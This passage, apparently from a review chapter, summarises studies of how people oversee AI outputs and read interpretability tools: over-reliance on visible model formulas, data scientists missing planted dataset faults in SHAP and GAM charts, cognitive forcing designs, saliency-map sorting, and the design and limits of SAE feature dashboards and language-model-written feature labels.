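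Clinicians did not find the task significantly more or less demanding with extra explanation. Their stress was about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale when the tumour's location was first shown than with the classification alone. The increases at the other two levels of explanation were smaller and not significant. Every clinician went through the levels in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have caused this difference or hidden a larger one.

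The experiment provides much less evidence about accuracy. The researchers analysed accuracy by how confident the AI was, not by how much explanation the clinicians saw, so it is unclear whether any level of explanation led to better diagnoses. They report that accuracy fell when the AI was at least 90% confident, which they attribute to over-reliance, but the fall was only 1.5 percentage points. In the same analysis, a drop of 8.7 points at low confidence was not significant. These figures are hard to reconcile, and neither deserves much weight. The effect on behaviour is more believable. Clinicians took longer and agreed with the AI less when its confidence was low, as a designer would want.

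### Three months of reading chatbot conversations

Screening trials count hits and misses but reveal little about how reviewers experience the work over time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far too many for the tutors to read. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. Over twelve weeks, the eight tutors therefore had to make at least 480 reviews, covering about a fifth of the total if no two tutors chose the same conversation.

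The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and called it boring, tedious and like a chore. After about two months, the researchers added several features to the interface, including a filter that let tutors choose conversations by criteria such as length. Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter because they could concentrate on the conversations that interested them most, though they still found the task repetitive. The filter is a form of triage in which the reviewer sets the rule. It made the work more bearable, but the study did not measure whether tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, and the most interesting conversations are not necessarily the ones with the worst problems. The tutors also had only about three weeks with the new features.

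The tutors were unsure throughout whether their comments made any difference, and this bothered them. The researchers used the comments once, to revise the assistant's instructions, and at least one tutor noticed the change. But tutors still could not see how any particular comment affected the assistant, and after the change one asked whether their reviews would be taken into account.

The tutors also had no clear standard for what counted as a mistake. One of them realised they had judged something to be a problem in one conversation and not a problem in another. A biopsy can settle whether a radiologist's suspicion was right, but the tutors had no comparable test for whether a hint gave away too much of an exercise. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show reviewers where they disagree, but that the people responsible for the assistant have to decide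 how it should behave.

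## Coefficients and attribution plots shown to laypeople and data scientists

The radiologists and tutors saw the scores or marks a model produced, but little about how it had produced them. Many interpretability tools show a model's workings, either as a readable formula or as a chart of how much each input contributed to an output. An input is a piece of information the model receives. Statisticians often call inputs "features", but they are different from the internal features that SAEs find.

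Two early studies gave reason to doubt that people who can see a model's workings will catch more of its mistakes. In one, laypeople who saw the workings corrected fewer of the model's errors. In the other, data scientists overlooked most of the faults that researchers had planted in a dataset.

### A price model with its formula on view

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants saw either its formula or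 only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone on all but one apartment, so nearly any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

The two-input formula, in dollars, was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The two multipliers are the model's coefficients. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the formula gives $1,015,000, and the real apartment sold for $925,000. But the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms the apartment has. To test whether people notice a bad prediction, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the formula gives about $1.5 million.

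The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that had no model. After ten practice apartments, they priced twelve more. For each one, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely. People with a model were more accurate than people without one, but less accurate than the model alone.

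On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. That apartment was invented and had no true price, so the researchers also included a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced. People who saw the formula made larger errors on the real apartment than those who saw only the prediction, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

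Because New York's high prices might have confused participants from elsewhere, the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices divided by ten. They found much the same pattern. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest pricing errors on ordinary apartments. That comparison was not preregistered, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

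### Overload, anchoring or persuasion

A third experiment had 1,000 participants, who priced all twelve apartments before they heard about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved with a standard formula:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. The score is 0 if the person ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its prediction. Scores did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Labeling the hidden model's predictions "human expert" instead of "model" also made no significant difference. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse than others at correcting the model's errors.

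Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the change. The first is information overload. The coefficients may have distracted participants from the unusual number of bathrooms, while people who had already priced the apartment themselves had looked at it properly. The second is anchoring, the tendency of a visible number to pull later estimates towards it. In the earlier experiments, participants could see their own guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. Those who knew the formula had guessed the prediction accurately, so for the unusual apartments their guess, like the prediction, was too high.

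To remove this anchor, a fourth experiment with 800 people dropped the guessing step. It used only the two-input model, and two invented apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms. For half of the participants, a red message pointed out this unusual combination and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than people who didn't, as before. With the message, estimates improved and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

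The result fits the overload explanation, but nobody measured what participants looked at, and three numbers are not much to take in. A visible formula might also persuade people, because someone who notices the three bathrooms can see exactly why the price is high and may accept it for that reason. Some participants may also have lowered their estimates just to comply with the message, which asked them to take the unusual layout into account. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that a visible formula can make errors harder to correct than they do for any explanation of why this happens.

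When testing the remedy, the researchers also knew in advance which apartments were unusual, an advantage few real tools would have. They suggest training a separate model to detect such cases, but if it raised many false alarms, people would probably learn to ignore the message.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

Most modern models have no formula that a person could read, so tools calculate attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to the output. SHAP, a widely used tool, bases these scores on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. The attribution graphs in a later section also score links between internal features.

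Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when it knows only the inputs in the set $S$. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill the gap, for example by averaging over values from other cases. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

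The term in square brackets is the change in output when $i$ is added to the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those inputs come before $i$. So the Shapley value is the average change in output when $i$ is added, taken over all orderings of the inputs.

Suppose a model outputs 10 with neither input A nor input B, 14 with A alone, 12 with B alone and 20 with both. A adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. B adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes after A, so its Shapley value is 4. The two values sum to 10, the difference between the output with both inputs and the output with neither.

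A bar chart of this prediction would show a bar of 6 for A and a bar of 4 for B, but not that the inputs interact. A adds 4 on its own and B adds 2, but together they add 10, and the method splits the extra 4 equally between them. Another model, in which A always adds 6 and B always adds 4, might produce the same chart with no interaction. Removing A would lower the output by 8 in the interacting model and by 6 in the other. An analyst who reads the bar as the effect of removing A would be wrong about the interacting model, and couldn't tell from the chart which model that was.

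Redundant inputs cause a similar problem. If A and B carry the same information and either one is enough to raise the output from 10 to 20, each gets a value of 5. Both inputs look moderately important in the plot, although removing either one alone would not change the output.

A generalised additive model (GAM) avoids these ambiguities because its prediction is a sum of curves, each depending on a single input. A tool can therefore plot every curve and show exactly what the model does. GAMs can be as accurate as more complex models on some datasets.

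### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well data scientists read such charts, using problems that occur in real work. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems. They then gave eleven others a dataset from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and charts from either SHAP or a GAM. Participants answered a question about each problem, which gave them a chance to notice it.

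| Problem | How it appeared in the test | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of the high earners, the age was replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal workers appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education appeared both as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours fell into four broad groups | 3 of 11 |
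| Outdated data | A question asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A question asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Most participants recognised the last two problems, which they could identify from general knowledge of machine learning. The other four were faults in the data. The eleven participants had 44 chances in total to notice one of these faults and did so only 11 times, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants were still confident that they understood the charts, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7.

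The replaced ages made the predictions spike at 38. One participant saw that this age had the strongest positive influence on income, did not know why, and concluded that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with the SHAP chart, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the test and the chart agreed because both depended on the same faulty ages. The chart accurately described a model trained on bad data, and checking that data would have required a source independent of the test and the chart. Some participants also trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

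The charts were not enough to ensure that participants found the faults. All eleven had a tool, so the sessions can't show whether the charts helped or hindered them.

A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience tested how well they understood the charts. About half saw charts on which the researchers had swapped the input names, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, or to consider the model less ready for use. Across all versions of the charts, about two thirds of participants rated the model as more ready for use than not.

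Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis on the chart of a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so on the chart of the whole model. About half misunderstood the axes completely, and many of these thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers. Participants with the GAM answered more factual questions correctly than those with SHAP and found the task less demanding. The two models were about equally accurate, so a simpler model may be a better choice when people need to understand how it works.

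People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People who thought they understood the charts better also tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. These analyses were exploratory, and the people who distrusted the model may have differed in other ways too.

### Newer tests of the same effects

Both studies are early and cover narrow settings, a single price model and a single income dataset. Newer experiments support the finding that people over-rely on AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and laypeople made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions did worse than people who had no AI help, whether the suggestion came as a label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. Expertise gave limited protection. When the AI gave only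 a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and laypeople 76%. With written reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The evidence on overload is more mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, describes a 100-person experiment in which longer explanations slowed responses and reduced satisfaction. It also describes a 70-person experiment in which performance did not differ significantly between people given little information and those given a lot.

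Explanations can reduce mental effort. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested them on Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next when each trial is slow or expensive. Participants found the task less mentally demanding with explanations in the form of rules, charts or text than in a baseline phase without them. With charts, the average rating fell from 66.0 to 59.6. Practice may account for part of the drop if the baseline phase came first.

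Whether a display makes checking easier may matter more than how much it shows. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The apartment formula made it easy to check the model's arithmetic, but no easier to judge whether the price was reasonable. Similarly, the SHAP charts helped people see what the model had learned about age, but not whether the ages were right.

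### Sorting saliency maps by agreement with people

Attributions for an image usually appear as a saliency map, which highlights the areas that mattered most to the output. Attributions for text appear as highlighted words. An analyst with thousands of maps will look at only a few, and may choose them because they are striking or confirm a suspicion. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that sorts the maps by how well they agree with human annotations.

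Let $G$ be the part of an image or text that a person has marked as relevant, and $S$ the part that the saliency method highlights. The tool calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \mathrm{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \mathrm{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how similar the two areas are. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the person's area that the method also highlights. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the highlighted area that the person marked. If a person marks 100 pixels, the method highlights 40, and 30 are in both, then GTC is 0.30, SC is 0.75 and IoU is 30/110, or about 0.27. The low GTC and high SC show that the model relied mainly on a small part of the area the person marked.

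Combining the scores with whether the prediction was correct gives eight patterns, which analysts can use as filters. These are examples from a model that labels photographs:

| Highlighted area | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as the marked area | A trailer truck recognised from the whole vehicle | A moped labelled as a motor scooter |
| A small part of the marked area | A tractor recognised from its tyre | A shopping cart with two dogs in it, labelled as a breed of dog |
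| The marked area and its surroundings | A streetcar recognised partly from the tracks | A trailer truck beside a field, labelled as a harvester |
| Mostly outside the marked area | A snowmobile recognised from a helmet | A moped near a church, labelled as a church |

Correct predictions with little overlap are especially useful to review because accuracy alone would never reveal them. A dermatologist used the tool for 30 minutes to examine a model for diagnosing skin cancer. Filtering for these predictions brought up harmless lesions that the model had classified correctly by relying on artefacts elsewhere in the image. In this dataset, the artefacts appeared only in images of harmless lesions, so the model could fail in a clinic where they also appear beside cancers. The dermatologist would have tolerated a few such cases, but decided to discard the model because there were so many.

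A researcher who had helped develop a saliency method spent 45 minutes using the tool to examine beer reviews. The original analysis had involved skimming a large unsorted file. With the reviews sorted, the researcher quickly noticed that general praise such as "beautiful" could be enough for the model to predict a high score for a beer's appearance. The researcher also found reviews with incomplete or incorrect annotations, which the first analysis had missed.

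These sessions are encouraging, but they involved two people and didn't compare the tool with unsorted maps. The tool also needs human annotations, which real datasets rarely have. Low agreement can mean that the model relies on the wrong thing, that the annotation is wrong, that the saliency method misrepresents the model, or even that the model uses something helpful. The dermatologist was intrigued when the model used skin around a lesion, since cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge. The scores are therefore better for deciding which maps to look at first than for grading the model.

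### Detail on request

Another answer to overload is progressive disclosure, which hides a model's internals until the user asks for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested this but left the idea for others to test. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, arrived at a similar design after interviewing six nursing staff and six AI experts. In their example, a system recommends a change in a patient's medication and justifies it with SHAP scores of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. The scores describe how the model reached its recommendation, but a nurse also needs to know why the change makes medical sense.

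Meske and colleagues recommend giving explanations in layers, with more detail for those who want it, to avoid what they call information overload. They illustrate their design principles with five screen mock-ups. The interviews are evidence that some users want simpler explanations, but nobody used the designs for real decisions, so the study can't show whether layers reduce overload or prevent mistakes.

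Selective display has had drawbacks in some experiments. In Kunar's mammogram experiments, students who had to request the software's boxes missed more cancers than those who saw them automatically. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small screens. All the explanations slowed people's choices, but structured ones slowed them less than unstructured text did. People were less satisfied with structured explanations that appeared adaptively than with unstructured text that was always visible.

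The content of the first layer probably matters more than the number of layers. People pricing the three-bathroom apartment needed to know that its layout was unusual, and a panel labelled "details" would not have helped someone who had no reason to open it. A safer design would show any warning about an unusual case immediately and put the coefficients behind a button.

### A judgement before the explanation

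A display can also withhold the AI's answer until people have given their own. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, automatic judgements so that people think more carefully. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 online participants, who were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

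Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note about its confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first and could then change it, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time. Those using the forcing designs did so 27% of the time, and people without AI 49%. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. They reduced the share of choices that followed the AI's mistake from 64% to 48%.

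Across all meals, however, forcing made no significant difference, with 57% correct choices compared with 56%. Because people did better when the AI was wrong but about the same overall, the published averages imply that they did roughly five percentage points worse when it was right. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much its errors matter.

It is less certain that committing to an answer first helps on its own, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs for their main comparison and found no significant differences among them. Other experiments provide some support. When people priced apartments before seeing the model, seeing its formula no longer put them at a disadvantage, and Kunar's students missed fewer cancers when the boxes appeared after their first answer.

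Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate explanations, at 2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale. They did not rate the task as harder, and their average trust and liking fell, but not significantly. However, the participants who liked and trusted their system most did worst when the AI was wrong. Committing to an answer first also means deciding many cases twice, which would take an analyst with hundreds of items to review a lot of extra time.

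The researchers split participants into halves by their need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thinking. The half who enjoy it more benefited more from the forcing designs on the full task of choosing both ingredients, but they liked and trusted those designs significantly less than the immediate explanations. The other half showed no significant difference in liking or trust. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest designs only for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

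People can still abandon an answer they have committed to when an AI suggests a different one. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In the 203 cases where a participant was right at first and the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants switched to a wrong answer 94 times (46%). When the AI was right, they corrected 42% of their initial mistakes. Overall accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, although the AI alone was right 78% of the time. Every participant answered first, so the experiment can't show how much that step helped.

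Participants then saw one of six kinds of support. Seeing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy, but questions from the AI that encouraged reflection did not. Only 18 people saw each kind, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

*AI Watchdog* also reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs were especially ineffective for people low in need for cognition. The form of the user's task seems to matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several designs for checking AI-assisted writing. People over-relied on the AI least with a design about its assumptions and most with one about what-if scenarios, and only these two designs differed significantly from each other.

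*Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool with which people commit to a reading of a SHAP plot by writing down what they think it shows. A language model turns what they wrote into a claim that can be checked against the data. The tool then dims the unrelated parts of the plot and, if necessary, adds a chart that suits the claim better. In one example, a user concluded from a scatter plot that blood pressure raised the predicted progression of diabetes in most patients. A second chart, which made the number of patients easier to judge, showed that this was wrong.

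The tool is a more direct response to the misreadings that Kaur and colleagues found than a general instruction to think harder. In a preliminary online test with 25 people, those who had overlooked an error in a statement about the original plot noticed it 56% of the time after seeing the enhanced version. The test had no comparison group, so participants might also have noticed some of these errors by looking at the original plot again.

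## The page that describes a single feature

An SAE feature starts out with only a number, unlike the named inputs in a SHAP plot, so an analyst who finds feature 3450 near the top of a ranking still has to work out what it responds to. The usual aid is a page that gathers the evidence about one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, published such pages for thousands of features from a small language model. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, made the layout standard and calls most of its pages "Anthropic-style" dashboards. Its search covers 50 million features and similar directions, so software has to fill in nearly all of the pages.

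### The parts of the page

The label is a short phrase at the top left that lets an analyst decide in a second or two whether to read on. It is a guess, usually by a language model, based on the evidence further down the page, and the phrase alone doesn't show how well it fits. One Neuronpedia page has two labels for the same feature, both written by Gemini 2.0 Flash using different labelling methods. One is "Quotation marks", and the other describes code snippets and parts of user interfaces, such as buttons and text fields. Both may be partly right, since interface code is full of quotation marks, but an analyst who saw only the first label would have a different idea of the feature from one who saw only the second.

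Below the label, the page shows texts on which the feature was active, with each token shaded by activation strength. These examples are the main evidence of when the feature is active, but they are much weaker evidence of when it is not. One of the features that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, but in a random sample of texts it was inactive on five instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", all of which activated a different Arabic feature. An analyst can't discover this from one feature's examples, so the researchers also built a display of all the features active on a given text.

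A histogram shows how often the feature reaches each level of activation. The density, shown beside it, is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. For a feature that promotes the word "dashboard", Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.003%. The page uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the density comes from the same passages, the feature was active on fewer than 100 tokens, a small sample for a histogram.

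The histogram also doesn't show which texts make up each bar. Bricken and colleagues could colour the bars for the Arabic feature because a computer can easily check whether a character belongs to Arabic script. They point out that most concepts, such as fantasy games, have no such simple test. A more general solution would be to let the analyst click on a bar and read a few of its texts.

Next come the output words that the feature makes more or less likely. To find them, the software multiplies the feature's direction $d_i$ by the matrix $U$ that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token:

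$$s_i = U\,d_i$$

Each number in $s_i$ estimates how much the feature directly raises or lowers one token's score, ignoring some rescaling inside the model. For the "dashboard" feature, the top tokens are spellings of that word, with values up to 2.17. The most suppressed tokens include "wine", "bite" and "EconPapers", with no value below −0.36. The list of suppressed tokens is probably noise, but it takes up as much space on the page as the list of promoted tokens.

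The output words can also reveal a problem with the label. Neuronpedia has a feature labelled as technical descriptions of user interfaces, but the words it promotes are "typical", "example", "sample" and equivalents in other languages. Perhaps the feature is active where a description is about to give an example. The values for these words are tiny, at most 0.10, so this explanation needs further checking.

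Output evidence is especially valuable because SAE training doesn't use it. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a model with randomly shuffled weights, many of its features still responded neatly to a single token, such as "span" or "file". So a tidy set of examples can reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Sensible output words are better evidence that the model uses the feature. The original pages also underlined the tokens whose predictions got better or worse when the researchers set the feature to zero. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script and slightly better at predicting a full stop.

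The last part is a box where analysts can type their own text and see whether the feature is active. It is the only part of the page that lets them look for evidence against the label. For the Arabic feature, they could try a Persian sentence, which uses the same script, and an Arabic sentence in Latin letters. If the feature responds to the script, it should be active on the Persian sentence and inactive on the transliterated Arabic. The box doesn't show what the model does with the feature, and its usefulness depends on the tests people think of. According to Neuronpedia's *embed iframe*, anyone who embeds a feature page in another website can switch the box off, and a narrow version of the page lists five promoted words instead of ten.

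### Why the strongest examples mislead

A page has room for a few dozen examples at most, and the obvious choice is the texts with the highest activations. These are the least typical of the texts that activate the feature, and they can look much more alike than the rest.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues examined units in BERT, an early language model from Google. For each of several collections of text, they looked for a shared pattern in the sentences that activated a unit most strongly. The top sentences from one collection often seemed to express a single, simple concept, but those from another suggested a different one. The same happened with directions that combine many units, which matters here because SAE features are directions too.

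The researchers call this an interpretability illusion and attribute it partly to BERT's tendency to give similar activations to sentences with similar meanings. As a result, the most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each dataset also contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Their main advice is to test any hypothesis about a unit on more than one dataset.

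A concept can also change with the strength of the activation within a single collection. Suppose an analyst is looking for a feature that tracks lying, and finds one with these activations (all the numbers are invented):

| Activation | Active tokens | Typical text | Share about lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 40 | A suspect gives a detective a false alibi | 95% |
| 5 to 8 | 600 | A witness tells a court what she saw | 30% |
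| 2 to 5 | 5,000 | A newspaper quotes a minister's statement | 10% |

If the page shows ten random examples from the top range, there is a 60% chance that all ten are about lying, and the analyst will probably label the feature "deception". Examples from the middle range suggest that the feature responds to people giving an account of events, whether true or false. An alarm set to go off at an activation of 5 would mark 640 tokens, but only about 218 of them (34%) would be in texts about lying. Showing five random examples from the middle range would almost certainly prevent the wrong label, because the chance that all five are about lying is about 0.2%.

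Concentrating on the strongest examples is reasonable because, as Bricken and colleagues note, large activations affect the model's predictions more, so it matters most to interpret those correctly. But weak activations can be so common that they add up to more. If the average activations in the three ranges are 9, 6 and 3, the top range accounts for only 2% of the feature's total activation. The researchers checked this for the Arabic feature by weighting the histogram by activation. Only 25% of the tokens on which the feature was barely active were in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those above an activation of 5. Most of the total activation still came from Arabic text, so the top examples gave the right impression of that feature.

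The remedy is to sample examples from the feature's whole range of activations. Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum, and drew examples from each. One of the researchers scored how well the examples in each interval fitted a single explanation, without knowing whether they came from an SAE feature or an ordinary unit. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for ordinary units, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Examples from higher intervals fitted the explanations better, so even good features become less clear as the activation falls.

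Instead of using equal intervals, a designer can sort the active tokens by strength and split them into groups of equal size, such as quarters. In the invented example, the strongest quarter would contain 1,410 tokens, only 40 of them from the top range, so five random examples from that quarter would probably include none of the false alibis. Equal intervals are better for showing rare, strong activations, while equal-sized groups better show what the feature usually does. Neither method fixes the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, because every example still comes from the same collection of text.

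### Experiments with example images

Researchers have measured how much examples help people, mostly with older image classifiers. Each unit in such a classifier responds to visual patterns, which are commonly illustrated in two ways. One is to show real photographs that activate the unit strongly. The other is feature visualisation, in which software starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to maximise the activation. These synthetic images often look striking, and their supporters expected them to isolate what the unit responds to, whereas a photograph of a dog's eye usually includes the rest of the dog.

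*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which ten people saw a set of images for one unit and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With synthetic images, they were right 82% of the time (guessing would give 50%). With real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time. They were also more confident with the real photographs and answered almost four seconds faster.

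A second experiment varied how many photographs its 23 participants saw. Accuracy was 73% with the single most activating photograph and 91% with nine of the most activating and nine of the least activating. Experience with image classifiers made no significant difference. Feature pages seldom include the least activating examples for contrast, although some participants considered them important.

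People may recognise which photograph activates a unit without knowing which part of it matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by showing participants two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asking which copy would activate the unit more. Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic images as examples, 66% to 67% with other kinds of examples, and 60% with none. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored 63%. The examples therefore taught people very little about what caused the activation, and synthetic images had no clear advantage.

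Both experiments used photographs from the extremes of the unit's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs with more than 1,900 people and 767 units from nine classifiers. With real photographs as examples, accuracy was around 80% for every classifier, and newer or larger ones were no easier to understand. For two of the classifiers, the researchers then chose slightly less extreme test photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with real examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones.

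So people who had learned about a unit from its strongest examples could not reliably recognise slightly weaker ones. The examples always came from the extremes, so the experiment didn't test whether examples from the middle of the range would have helped. It also used ordinary units, which often respond to several concepts, so people might do better with SAE features.

### Labels written by a language model

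Reading examples takes time. In a 2026 test of a tool for checking labels, three interpretability researchers needed 45 to 56 seconds per feature to judge whether its labels fit. At 50 seconds each, one person would need almost six working weeks to check the 16,384 features of a fairly small SAE. Skimming the labels at three seconds each would take less than two working days.

To produce a label, software gives a language model evidence about the feature and asks for a short description. One of Neuronpedia's methods, which imitates one Anthropic used, supplies the ten output tokens the feature promotes most and 24-token excerpts around its strongest activations. The labelling model therefore receives only the strongest examples, like a person who reads only the top of the page. In the invented example, it would probably also label the feature "deception".

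A second step scores the label by how well someone who knows only the label can predict the feature's activation. Bricken and colleagues, building on a method from OpenAI, had Claude read a label and predict the feature's activation on 540 tokens it had not seen. Half of the excerpts containing these tokens came from across the feature's activation range. They also had Claude use only the label to pick out the words the feature promotes, which is a stricter test because the labels were based on the input texts alone. Claude was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for ordinary units, compared with 50% for guessing.

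Neuronpedia offers a score in which a model sees excerpts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlighting fits the label. The test uses ten excerpts from each tenth of the feature's range and 100 excerpts on which the feature is inactive, with random tokens highlighted. The score is the average of two rates:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

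Here $P$ is the number of active excerpts and $TP$ is the number of these that the model gets right. $N$ and $TN$ are the same counts for inactive excerpts. A label scores 0.90 if it leads the model to the right answer on 90 of 100 active excerpts and 90 of 100 inactive ones.

This sampling avoids testing a label only on the strongest examples, but half of the excerpts are active, which is very different from ordinary text. A label can therefore get a high score even when it is far too broad. Labels for rare features have the same base-rate problem as automatic flags for rare faults. If a feature is active in 1 passage out of 1,000 and the error rates stay the same, fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the label would activate the feature.

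A wrong label is more dangerous when it is a short, fluent phrase, because it gives the analyst no reason to check. Other failures are clearly not finished descriptions. One Neuronpedia label is a long stretch of the labelling model's working notes, which first link the feature to "fact" and then raise the possibility that it represents something more general. Another, in a Neuronpedia list of recent labels, starts with lists of tokens and instructions the model had written for itself. Such notes at least show that the interpretation was uncertain.

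### Finding out why a label failed

A low score doesn't tell an analyst whether the label is bad or the feature has no clear meaning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for telling these apart, the one that the three interpretability researchers tested. It shows 20 examples per feature, five from each quarter of the activation range, together with labels from three different language models. Phrases that the models agree on appear as a group, and each label has three scores. The analyst assigns every feature to one of five categories:

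| Category | What the analyst finds | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels fit the examples | No fault |
| Missed syntax | The labels overlook a shared spelling or word part | Labelling model |
| Missed context | The labels overlook a shared topic or tone | Labelling model |
| Noisy activation | The examples have nothing clear in common | SAE |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | SAE |

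Better instructions for the labelling model might fix a label that misses a spelling pattern, but they can't make a noisy feature meaningful, which would take a better SAE.

The three researchers each spent about two hours on the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They judged a small number by hand, and software extended their judgements to the rest. By their combined estimates, roughly half the features were well explained and most of the others were noisy.

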